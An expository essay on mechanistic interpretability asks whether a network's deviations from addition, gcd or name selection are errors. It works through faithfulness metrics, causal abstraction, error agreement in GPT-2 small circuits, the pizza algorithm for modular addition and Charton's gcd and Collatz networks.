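The claim about meaning is much more plausible for GPT-J. If "it computes a + b" is meant to imply that 1,950 answers are errors, and not just to summarize the outputs roughly, then it depends on a standard of correctness. Someone who rejected every such standard could not understand the implication that those answers are errors.

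### A network that learned a principle

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use circuits to argue that networks can understand things. The highest grade they recognize is *principled understanding*, which a model has when it no longer relies on memorized cases but implements an algorithm that generates the correct outputs for a whole class of inputs. Their main example is the network that adds modulo 113. In their view, it discovered the principle behind the sums in its training data, which lets it give the correct answer "for all possible inputs".

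A skeptic has little to object to in that last phrase, because it remains true if "the correct answer" is replaced with "the sum modulo 113". Many functions would fit the training data alone, but the network's answers to the other questions rule out every function except addition. The researchers who found the circuit knew that the task was addition, but that only bears on how they found it.

The definition is harder to apply to a network that makes mistakes. The five-digit adder also has a compact procedure that covers far more cases than it could have memorized. If "correct outputs" means sums, the procedure fails on long carries and the network lacks principled understanding of addition. But if it means the values of short-carry addition, the network may perfectly understand the principle of that operation. So we have to decide which outputs are correct before we can tell what the network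 has understood.

Beckmann and Queloz also discuss models in which several mechanisms compete. In one case, researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument, alongside mechanisms that respond to its content. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations", than if they were sensible. Beckmann and Queloz say that the mechanisms responding to content drown out the circuit that handles logical form.

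As a causal claim, this is neutral about correctness, since one signal can drown out another whether or not the second is right. But they also say that whatever genuine understanding a model has is buried under shallower heuristics, which treats the formal circuit as the part that gets things right. One could instead say that the model computes how believable an argument is, using both form and content. Even if the formal circuit judged validity perfectly in isolation, the whole model would still compute a different function. Calling the model's answers errors requires a reason to judge the whole model by that one circuit. An instruction to consider only validity might be such a reason, but it comes from outside the weights.

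In discussing concepts, Beckmann and Queloz do consider where a standard of correctness could come from. Researchers at Anthropic forced an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model said it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz call this a misapplication of the term, and note that genuine concepts are supposed to allow for a difference between correct and incorrect use. They mention two possible sources of that difference. It may be enough that people can assess the model's outputs, or training may, by selecting for an internal state's effects, give that state the function of representing a particular thing. Someone who wants to call 0901 a mistake could apply either proposal to the five-digit adder.

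## Where the right answer enters the measurements

Nikankin and colleagues tested their arithmetic circuit only on questions the model had answered correctly, so the right answers entered the evidence through the choice of questions. Right answers can also enter through the formula researchers use to score a circuit. This score is usually called *faithfulness*, meaning how closely the circuit's behavior matches the whole network's after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. In practice, some formulas compare the circuit with the correct answers, some compare it with the network's own output, and others compare the network with an algorithm it might be following.

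### The formulas

Several common measures use y, the correct answer to the question x:

- Task loss is the average of −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the circuit gives to the correct answer.
- Accuracy is the share of questions on which y gets the circuit's highest logit.
- Logit difference is y's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, averaged over the questions.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, turn the logit difference m into a ratio:

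faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A ratio of 1 means that the circuit favors the correct answer as strongly as the network does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that the ratio can exceed 1 if the circuit favors the correct answer more strongly than the network does.

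Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used "faithfulness" for two different goals, and they gave each its own score. A circuit does well on the first score if its ratio is high, which favors including the parts that help with the task. It does well on the second if its ratio is close to 1, and Mueller and colleagues recommend this score for explaining everything a network does, including undesirable behavior. But both scores use the correct answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes even the second score as a test of whether circuits prefer the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. A more general formula in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) also uses the correct answer. It takes the difference between s(N(x), y) and s(C(x), y), where N is the network, C is the circuit, and s scores an output against the correct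 answer y. If a question has a hundred possible answers and the network gets it wrong, a circuit can match the network's score and still give a different wrong answer.

Other measures leave y out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the probabilities that the network and the circuit give to every possible answer k:

D = Σ p_N(k) ln(p_N(k) / p_C(k))

It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. *Answer agreement* is the share of questions on which the circuit and the network give the same answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, recommended keeping human-provided labels out of faithfulness tests. They argued that labels bring in people's views about what a model *should* do, and that an explanation ought to cover a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

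The remaining group of measures uses *interchange interventions*, which are swaps like those that Pîslar and colleagues made in GPT-2 small. In an example from Mueller and colleagues, researchers run the network on 17 + 25 and overwrite the values that supposedly hold the carry with the values from a run on 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the network adds column by column, it should answer 32. The score is again the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Since 32 is the wrong answer to both questions, the prediction has to come from the algorithm.

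### One mistake under six measures

The invented two-digit adder answers 28 to 19 + 19 because its carry on that question is only 0.42. Suppose that on each of its five questions it chooses between the correct sum and an answer that is off by ten. The correct sum's logit is 4 higher than the wrong answer's on four of the questions and 0.4 lower on 19 + 19.

There are two candidate circuits for this network. Circuit A has the same logits as the network except on 19 + 19, where the correct sum leads by 0.4, so the circuit answers 38. Its supporters say that the network performs exact addition. Circuit B matches the network on 19 + 19, but on the other questions the correct sum leads by only 2, so it gives all the network's answers with less confidence. Its supporters say that the network adds but misses the carry in 19 + 19.

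| Measure | Network | Circuit A | Circuit B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 0.197 | 0.117 | 0.284 | A |
| Accuracy | 80% | 100% | 80% | A |
| Logit-difference ratio | 1 | 1.05 | 0.49 | A |
| KL divergence from the network | 0 | 0.016 | 0.058 | A |
| Answer agreement with the network | 100% | 80% | 100% | B |
| Successful swaps, under each side's algorithm | – | 80% | 100% | B |

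The ratio assumes that the logit difference is zero when everything is ablated. The last row covers all 25 ways of copying the carry from one question's run into another's or back into the same run. If the network adds ten whenever the carry value is above 0.5, exact addition wrongly predicts the outcomes of the five swaps that use the carry from 19 + 19, while the algorithm with the missed carry correctly predicts all 25 outcomes.

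The KL divergence row is surprising because it favors circuit A, which corrects the network's mistake, even though the calculation doesn't use the correct answer. On 19 + 19, the network is nearly undecided, with a probability of 60% for 28 and 40% for 38. Circuit A reverses these figures, which changes the answer but is only a small change in the probabilities. KL divergence is higher for circuit B because its lower confidence on the other four questions is a larger change in the probabilities, although it doesn't change any answers.

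Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found that this happens often. They compared pairs of equally large circuits that automated methods had found for four language-model tasks. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, KL divergence favored the circuit that was worse at reproducing the model's behavior on new prompts. On three tasks, they measured that behavior by agreement with the model's answers, including its mistakes. On the fourth, which involves completing a range of years, they counted any later year as a success, so that measure depended on the right answer.

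Some of this disagreement comes from ablation rather than from mistakes. Ablation changes the signals that reach the parts inside the circuit, so those parts no longer work under their usual conditions. When Geng and colleagues restored selected original signals, 96 of 100 persistent wrong rankings reversed. The results also depend on which values ablation substitutes. Among circuits that Geng and colleagues made by editing a published one for the year task, the worse circuit had the better KL divergence in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, but in 53.4% when they were zeros.

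Averages can also hide differences because, as *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes, a circuit's logit difference can be larger or smaller than the model's, and these departures can cancel out. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied circuits that score well on average but very badly on some individual prompts. They consider this mostly harmless, because the ratio divides by the size of the model's own response, so a modest difference can look enormous when that response is small. That is a good reason not to treat every extreme ratio as a failure of the circuit. But a changed answer is still a failure, and answers change most easily where the model's preference is weak.

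### What a lower loss shows

Replacing the invented network with circuit A lowers the loss from 0.197 to 0.117. The loss also fell when Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits of the network that adds modulo 113 with their ideal formula. This shows that the residual, which the formula leaves out, made the network slightly worse at adding. It doesn't show that the residual is no part of what the network computes, because it leaves open whether the network computes addition.

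Suppose we count 28 as the right answer to 19 + 19 and keep the other four labels. The network's loss falls from 0.197 to 0.117, and circuit A's rises from 0.117 to 0.197. The residual that hurt performance under the original label now helps it, although neither the network nor the circuit has changed.

We could also use the network's own probabilities as the labels. The expected loss of a circuit on a question is then

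−Σ p_N(k) ln p_C(k) = H + D

where H is the entropy of the network's probabilities, which is the same for every circuit, and D is the KL divergence. Since D is never negative, no replacement can lower this loss. By this standard, circuit A raises the loss from 0.207 to 0.223, and every residual that affects the probabilities is useful.

Whether a residual helps or hurts therefore depends on the labels used to compute the loss, and choosing those labels means choosing which answers count as right. The choice matters little for the network that adds modulo 113, because the ideal formula doesn't change its answers. But a formula that gave exact sums would lower GPT-J's loss partly by changing 1,950 of its answers.

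### Circuits that miss the network's mistakes

If labels favor circuits that correct the network's mistakes, one remedy is to choose circuits without using labels. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits chosen this way, and older ones worked out by hand, reproduce a network's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues' main task is indirect object identification. When a prompt says that Sara and Courtney went to the hospital and ends with "Courtney gave a bone to", the right continuation is "Sara", the name that hasn't been repeated. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong one of the two names on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. In a second task, a small four-layer model fills in the documentation of a Python function by choosing the next argument name from 14 candidates, and it is wrong 35% of the time. The researchers also used six combinations of models and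 tasks from MIB, including school science questions and subtraction. The models were Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, all from 2024.

They calculated answer agreement separately for two groups of prompts:

- Correct agreement is the share of prompts the network gets right on which the circuit gives the same answer.
- Error agreement is the share of prompts the network gets wrong on which the circuit gives the *same wrong* answer.

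If the circuit gives the right answer where the network was wrong, that counts against the circuit. Labels are needed only to sort the prompts into groups. A skeptic who denied that GPT-2 small ought to name the indirect object could rename the groups "follows the rule" and "departs from the rule" and get the same numbers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the published manual circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, and circuits from three automated methods, ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. All three automated methods used KL divergence to match the model's full output distribution, without labels. The table gives the results when average values replace everything outside the circuit.

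| Circuit | Logit-difference ratio | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Correct agreement, matched margins | Error agreement, matched margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.0% | 11.1% |

The circuits gave the same answer as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Two of the three circuits chosen without labels reproduced fewer of the model's errors than the manual circuit did. The manual circuit's ratio of 0.96 looks excellent. Its overall answer agreement, about 98.8%, would look excellent too, because the model makes so few mistakes.

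That rarity might also explain the result, because covering rare cases adds little when a method looks for a small circuit. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half the total weight when ACDC searched for a circuit. Error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Rarity therefore explains part of the result, but it can't explain all of it. For Gemma-2 on the harder science questions, 38% of the prompts used to find the circuit were errors, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones.

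Errors also tend to have small margins, which makes them easy to flip. To check whether this accounts for the gap, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a prompt that the model got right by the same margin, to within 0.1 logits. This narrowed the gap for GPT-2 small, but most of it remained, as the last two columns of the table show.

On the science questions, margins explain much more of the difference. One circuit for Llama-3.1, with 2% of the connections, reproduced 80.0% of all the right answers to the harder questions and 54.9% of the errors, but only 46.7% of the right answers with matched margins. That circuit did poorly on answers with small margins, whether they were right or wrong. For the Python task, the EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the wrong answers and 65.6% of the right ones, even without matching. So the failure to reproduce errors is common but not universal,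 and the evidence for it is strongest in GPT-2 small.

Parts that the manual circuit leaves out turned out to matter there. Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular kind of position in the prompt, and selected 63. On 26,000 new prompts, where the model made 225 errors, the additions raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered the share of correct answers it reproduced from 99.3% to 98.9%. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced a median of 29% of the errors and at most 41%, and shifting the manual circuit's output toward the repeated name reproduced 20%. The choice of heads therefore matters. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell somewhat more, by 0.85 percentage points.

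The researchers then traced how the added heads produce the wrong names. In the manual circuit, some heads copy a name from the prompt to the output, and others steer them away from the repeated name. Some of the added heads carry information about the object, such as the bone, which alters this steering. Inserting only the altered steering signal into the manual circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 newly recovered errors. Zhang and colleagues also substituted the object information from an otherwise identical prompt about a snack, which restored the right name in 107 of the 137 cases. When they held the steering signal fixed during this substitution, 68 of those corrections disappeared. Five heads in the first layer act by a separate route, changing how later heads retrieve the correct name. Changing that retrieval signal in the manual circuit reproduced 35 of the errors.

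These traces are convincing evidence that the added heads cause many of the errors, but they cover one circuit on one task, and Zhang and colleagues don't know which feature of the object's name matters. They recommend error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit, as another of their experiments shows. Replacement values drawn from error prompts raised error agreement for GPT-2 small, but a plain shift of the output toward the repeated name, which explains nothing, raised it at least as much.

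A measure that doesn't use labels can still leave the errors out of the description, because it can favor a circuit that handles the common cases and omits whatever produces the rare ones. Reproducing the errors also doesn't determine how to classify them. One could describe the 63 additions as part of how GPT-2 small chooses a name or as interference with that process, and both descriptions fit all of these measurements.

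### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Interchange interventions belong to a theory called *causal abstraction*. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the theory to define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. Their exact condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H is the algorithm. An intervention i changes the network, for example by overwriting a value, and ω(i) is the corresponding change to the algorithm. Run gives all the resulting values, and τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm.

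In the invented adder, setting the network's carry value to 0.97 must have the same result as setting the algorithm's carry to 1. The translation can treat different values as the same, so a network can satisfy the exact condition even if many of its internal values differ from the algorithm's, but a single difference in output violates it.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a network that almost satisfies the condition. Its task is to say whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the network does this, except that one pair of different objects puts it into the state that normally goes with matching objects, and it gives the wrong output. Strictly speaking, the network implements a different algorithm, which treats this pair as matching but is otherwise the same as the obvious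 one, because that algorithm satisfies the condition exactly. Still, it seems natural to say that the network misrepresents the pair.

This is Kripke's problem with the deviant algorithm in place of quus. Geiger and colleagues mention several possible reasons to favor the obvious algorithm. The network may belong to a larger system that treats the odd response as an error and tends to correct it, or the simpler algorithm may be a better guide to new cases. They conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on giving some abstractions priority over others that may be more accurate. The exact condition doesn't set that priority, since it favors the algorithm that fits.

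The condition also depends on which translations one allows. Researchers usually allow only simple ones, such as rotations. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem that Sutter and colleagues published in 2025. With no limits on the translation, a large enough network with roughly reversible layers implements every algorithm for the task it solves, so claims about its intermediate steps become much easier to satisfy. But the theorem assumes that the network already gives the algorithm's outputs, so it can't support the claim that a network with wrong answers exactly implements addition.

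According to *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), perfect matches are unlikely in networks trained on complex real-world tasks, so researchers need a condition that allows for degrees of matching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) provides one, which requires choosing a measure of how far apart two results are, a probability for each intervention, a statistic such as the average, and a cutoff.

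In one of its examples, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the simpler one adds only multiples of ten. Numbers in the detailed model are translated into the simpler one by rounding down to a multiple of ten. For 18 + 15, the detailed model gives 33, which rounds down to 30, while the simpler model gives 10 + 10 = 20. The results differ by ten whenever the units digits produce a carry, which happens in the same 45% of cases that Smith gets wrong, so the average distance is 4.5. Distance is the same in both directions, so this average doesn't show which model is wrong.

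The statistic determines how much a rare mistake matters. An earlier framework, presented in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019), used the largest distance, which would be 10 in this example, instead of an average. If a network differs from addition on one question in a million, its average distance is close to zero, but its largest distance could be as great as that of a network that is always wrong.

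The share of successful swaps is a special case of the approximate condition, an average in which each swap counts as a match or a mismatch. If researchers copy values only from a question's run into that same question, nothing changes inside the network, and the score is how often the network's outputs match the algorithm's. If the algorithm is exact addition, this score is ordinary accuracy. The formula then includes the correct sums only because researchers chose exact addition as the hypothesis, and it also works for short-carry addition.

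Labels can also enter before the scoring starts. In this part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues discard every example in which the model gets either question wrong, and they suggest explaining failures as a possible extension. This filtering doesn't guarantee a good score. Llama-3.1 8B answers 96% of the benchmark's addition questions correctly, but when the researchers used a method called distributed alignment search to locate its carry, the swaps gave the predicted answer only 65% of the time in the best layer. Correct answers are therefore only weak evidence that a model adds by the textbook method.

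A single percentage also doesn't show where the failures are. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method for finding groups of inputs on which every swap succeeds. In the invented adder, the four questions other than 19 + 19 form such a group if the hypothesis is exact addition, and all five do if the hypothesis includes the missed carry.

### Axioms for descriptions

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues take a related approach in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They treat a circuit description as a program whose steps line up with successive parts of the network. At each stage, a function α translates the network's values into the program's symbols, and a function γ translates symbols back into values. Each of four axioms must hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε for inputs from a chosen distribution:

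- Prefix equivalence: after any number of steps from the start, the symbols read off the network are the ones the program has computed.
- Component equivalence: any one step of the program, starting from the symbols read off the network just before it, gives the symbols read off just after it.
- Prefix replaceability: the network's output stays the same if the program carries out the first steps and the network does the rest.
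- Component replaceability: the network's output stays the same if the program carries out any one step.

In simplified notation, the last axiom requires

Pr[N(x) = N_after(γ(h(α(N_before(x)))))] ≥ 1 − ε

where h is the program's step and N_before and N_after are the parts of the network on either side of it. The program has to match N(x), the network's own answer, whether that is right or wrong. No correct answer appears in any of the four axioms, and Palumbo and colleagues note that the test data don't need labels.

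The axioms about prefixes are necessary because small errors at single steps can add up. Nanda and colleagues had tested the steps of the modulo-113 addition network only one at a time. Palumbo and colleagues also tested them in sequence and found no failures in about 8,900 questions. Their ε of 0.000335 is the upper confidence limit for that result. For the step that combines the two pointers, they treated two internal values as equal if they had identical effects on everything later. When they instead rounded the values to one decimal place, ε was 1, the worst possible score. Whether a difference between values counts as a failure therefore depends on the rule for treating values as equal. One can apply the rule based on later effects without knowing any correct sums.

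They also studied a network that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses can be made true, and compared two descriptions of its neurons. The more detailed description better predicted which neurons were active (ε of 0.18 against 0.31), but the simpler one better predicted the network's answers (ε of 0.0029 against 0.0128). The network was wrong about 0.24% of the time, less than the simpler description's ε of 0.29%. A description could therefore fail to predict any of the network's mistakes and still meet that ε. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in circuits with high overall agreement. Testing the wrong answers separately would expose it here too.

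Causal abstraction and the axioms require a chosen algorithm, a translation and, unless the match is exact, a tolerance for mismatches. They don't require a standard of correctness for the network. A mismatch counts against the description, but the formulas alone give no reason to treat it as the network's error.

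## Deviations that turned out to follow a rule

A mismatch between a description and a network can also mean that the description is incomplete, as with the attention heads missing from the published circuit for GPT-2 small. In simpler cases, from small arithmetic networks, a short formula accounts for a residual that would have been easy to call noise. In networks that add modulo 59, the residual helps the network output the sum. In networks trained to find greatest common divisors, the residual is part of a different function, which the network computes almost perfectly.

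### The pizza algorithm and its weak spot

The "pizza" pattern that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found in most designs first appeared in transformers that add modulo 59. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) fixed the attention heads of some networks so that both inputs always got equal weight. The "clock" algorithm, their name for the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had described, requires multiplying a function of one input by a function of the other. Fixing the attention removes the easiest way for a transformer to do this, but the networks still learned to add.

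Both algorithms start by turning a and b into pointers on a circle. The pizza algorithm then takes the point halfway between the two tips, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

where w = 2πk/59 for a frequency k. The direction of this point depends only on a + b, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center of the circle. The 59 possible sums give 59 lines, which divide the circle into slices like a pizza, and the network has to find the slice that contains the midpoint. The score for each answer c is then

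|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The clock formula contains only the second factor. The first factor weakens the algorithm when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the center, where all the slices meet, so every answer's score is close to zero.

The midpoint's direction is w(a + b)/2, so the neurons must double this angle. Zhong and colleagues ran every input and confirmed that they do. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how the neurons do this. They trained 151 networks and closely studied one with key frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, which answers all 3,481 questions correctly.

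Each neuron in this network has a *phase*, φ, an angle that sets the direction in which it measures the midpoint. Apart from the factor that depends on a − b, its output is ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)). The weight from the neuron to answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the phase on the way out is twice the phase on the way in. If a network had infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their combined contribution would be the integral

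∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

taken over a full circle. The real network has 512 neurons, and each contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights.

The rectangles miss the true area by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. One reason is that the phases are unevenly spaced. At frequency 12, the gaps between them average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Yip and colleagues can't yet explain why the error is so small. Using the weights alone, without running all the inputs, they could prove only an upper bound of 48% to 70%. They suspect that the errors from crowded and sparse stretches of phases partly cancel out, but they can't calculate this effect efficiently.

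### Why the wrong formula fits better

A more puzzling mismatch was that the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's logits and the pizza formula 86%, even though the network's fixed attention heads can't do the clock's multiplication. Someone who went by fit alone would have concluded that this was a clock network with a little noise.

The explanation lies in a small part of the neurons' input. For most neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variance in the input. The largest component of the remainder is almost always at *twice* that frequency, and its phase is twice the main phase plus half a turn. Yip and colleagues show that these secondary frequencies add a term to the logits that is proportional to

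−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c))

When the pointers for a and b are opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so the term gives the right answer the most help just where the main term vanishes. The reason is easier to see from the identity

2 cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(c − 2a)) + cos(w(c − 2b))

Because of the minus sign, the secondary frequencies lower the scores of answers near 2a and 2b. If a and b are opposite each other on the circle, then 2a and 2b are the same point, and a + b is directly across from it. Lowering the scores near 2a and 2b therefore raises the score of a + b.

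The question 30 + 3 shows the repair at work. At frequency 12 the two pointers are 5.49 turns apart, which puts them almost exactly opposite each other, and |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is only 0.027. Suppose that all four frequencies have equal weight and that the repair is a quarter as strong as the main term, which is roughly its strength in the network. The right answer, 33, then gets these scores:

| Frequency | Main term | Repair | Sum |
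|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 18 | 0.73 | −0.02 | 0.71 |
| 21 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| 22 | 0.98 | −0.23 | 0.75 |
| Total | 2.08 | 0.19 | 2.27 |

The repair increases the score about tenfold at frequency 12 but lowers it at frequency 22, where the pointers are close together. The total hardly changes, but the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answers, 30 and 36, grows from 0.44 to 0.83.

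The same arithmetic explains why the clock formula fits so well. With the main term alone, the right answer's score at a given frequency varies between 0 and 1, depending on a − b, and the repair narrows that range to between 0.25 and 0.75. The clock formula doesn't depend on a − b, so the repair moves the logits toward it. Yip and colleagues confirmed this by splitting ReLU(x) into |x|/2 and x/2. The part of the logits that comes from |x|/2 fits the pizza formula at 99% and the clock formula at 85%. The x/2 half would contribute nothing if the neurons contained only their main frequencies.

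The repair improves the margin, and with it the loss, but the network doesn't need it to get the answers right. Since 59 is odd, two pointers are never exactly opposite, so every main term is highest at the correct sum, even if only barely. Yip and colleagues also note that the network would work with the |x|/2 part alone. In one of Zhong and colleagues' networks, however, a similar residual affected a few answers. They had noticed extra circles at doubled frequencies, which they called "accompanying pizzas". The three main circles alone gave 99.7% accuracy, and all six together gave 100%, a difference of about ten questions. Zhong and colleagues judged that the extra circles play no significant role in the final network, and conjectured that the circles form early in training to compensate for the weak spot and then shrink under weight decay.

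The doubling appears in about 84% of the neurons across all 151 networks. Whether it counts as a residual still depends on the level of description. McCracken and colleagues found that the neurons in one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks respond to approximate cosets, just as the neurons in a clock network do. At that coarser level, the pizza and the clock are versions of one algorithm.

### The largest number on the list

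The greatest common divisor (gcd) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the gcd of 45 and 60 is 15. In *Learning the greatest common divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to read two numbers up to a million, digit by digit, and output their gcd.

With ordinary base-10 digits, the best network gave the right answer for 84.7% of random pairs. High accuracy is easy to achieve on these pairs because about 61% of them have a gcd of 1, so the score is weak evidence that the network is a decent gcd calculator with some noise. When Charton tested pairs in which every gcd from 1 to 100 was equally common, the network got only 13 of the 100 gcds right: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.

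Its other answers are just as predictable. The network outputs the largest number on this list that divides the true gcd.

| True gcd | Network's answer | Share of pairs that get this answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 100% |
| 15 | 5 | 100% |
| 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 10 | 100% |
| 32 | 16 | 99.9% |
| 75 | 25 | 100% |
| 96 | 16 | 99.8% |

This rule gives 5 for 45 and 60, because 1 and 5 are the only numbers on the list that divide 15.

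Charton's explanation is that the network tests divisibility by looking at the last digits. A number is divisible by 5 if it ends in 0 or 5, and by 4 if its last two digits form a multiple of 4. Divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits, so 3 is missing from the list. Networks that read numbers in other bases have different lists. In base 2, the network in effect counts the zeros at the end of each number, and its list contains only powers of two. In base 31, the list contains only 1 and 31.

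The base-10 list has a simple description, since it consists of all the divisors of 400 up to 100. For gcds in that range, the rule therefore amounts to

g(a, b) = gcd(a, b, 400)

the largest number that divides a, b and 400. One can check this against the accuracy on random pairs. The share of pairs with gcd k is 6/(π²k²), and adding this up over the divisors of 400 gives 84.3%, close to the 84.7% that Charton measured.

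The same network can be described as computing the gcd and getting 87 of the first 100 values wrong, or as computing gcd(a, b, 400) and almost never making a mistake. By Charton's figures, about 99.9% of pairs with the same gcd get the same answer.

More training can change the function without making it less regular. A network that read numbers in base 1000 had the same 13 gcds on its list after about 25 million examples, and the list did not change for some 30 million more. Within the next 1.5 million, its accuracy on pairs with a gcd of 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. It then learned multiples of 3, and its list became the divisors of 1,200 up to 100. Even much better networks follow the rule. When Charton included more small numbers in the training data, a network in base 2401 reached 99.1% accuracy on random pairs and got 73 of the first 100 gcds right. It still answered 7 when the gcd was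 49, 27 when it was 81, and 1 when it was any prime from 29 to 97.

The rule covers both the classes into which a network sorts pairs and the answer it gives for each class. In another experiment, Charton trained a base-10 network on data in which all gcds from 1 to 100 were equally common. The classes were much the same as before, but the network's answer for each class kept changing. For example, all pairs with a gcd of 1, 3, 7, 9, 11 and so on form one class. At one check, the network answered 1 for the whole class. Two checks later it answered 73, then 7, then 13. Its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 4% in two checks, although the classes had barely changed.

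With ordinary training data, the answer for each class is its smallest member, which is also the most common and so the best guess for a system that can't tell the members apart. Among random pairs whose gcd is in the class containing 5, 15, 35, 45 and so on, about 84% have a gcd of exactly 5. The answer 5 for 45 and 60 therefore has a good explanation in terms of gcds, but one that depends on the training data.

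### Right steps, wrong number of steps

Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, later found similar errors in a harder task, a calculation from the Collatz problem, which is a puzzle about sequences of whole numbers. Starting from an odd number n, the calculation replaces n with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves it until it is odd again. From 55, this gives 83, 125 and 188, then 94 and 47, so the answer is 47.

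Charton and Narayanan trained 56 networks, one for each base from 2 to 57, and their accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7%. The base-27 network reached 71%. For numbers like 55, which need three upward steps, it had learned only the cases in which a single halving is enough. When such a number needs more than one, the network's answer is the result of halving once, which for 55 would be 94. About three quarters of this network's errors are exactly the right answer multiplied by a power of two. These errors and the correct answers together make up 93% of its outputs. The best networks' rare errors are less regular. In base 24, most are within 3% of the right answer but don't follow such a simple formula.

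Charton and Narayanan conclude that the networks learn a collection of exact functions, each with a fixed number of upward steps and halvings, rather than an approximation of the Collatz calculation. They add that the gcd networks also learned one class of inputs at a time instead of getting gradually closer to the gcd on all inputs.

They also say that in most failures the network does the correct calculation but misjudges the number of steps. This diagnosis is useful because it locates the difficulty in counting the steps, not in the arithmetic. But it judges the network by the Collatz rule. Someone could instead describe a procedure that limits the number of halvings and say that the network follows it correctly.

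Some residuals contain no hidden function of this kind. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), transformers learned to add four numbers of up to three digits each. While the lower digits were still often wrong, the answers clustered around the true sum in a roughly bell-shaped spread that narrowed with training. Here "the sum, plus or minus an error" remains the best short description. Larger language models can make both kinds of error, as Bie and colleagues found with patterned misalignments and random-looking carrying faults. But even the misalignments define a rival function less neatly than Charton's list does, because shifting one number by a few places predicts what the wrong answer will be but not which questions will get one.

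### A faulty gcd calculator?

In the pizza network, f and g were the same from the start, so there were no wrong answers for the finer description to explain. That description showed that a residual in the logits supports the same answers as the main term, which makes "this network adds modulo 59" a better account of what the network's parts do. In the gcd network, f and g differ, and the finer description supports g. "Gcd with noise" was the shortest summary available before Charton found the rule, but gcd(a, b, 400) is nearly as short and leaves out far less.

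The number 400 isn't arbitrary for a network that reads base-10 digits, because its only prime factors are 2 and 5, which are also the prime factors of 10. People have a reason to be interested in the gcd because it is more familiar to them, but that doesn't make it the more natural function for the network.

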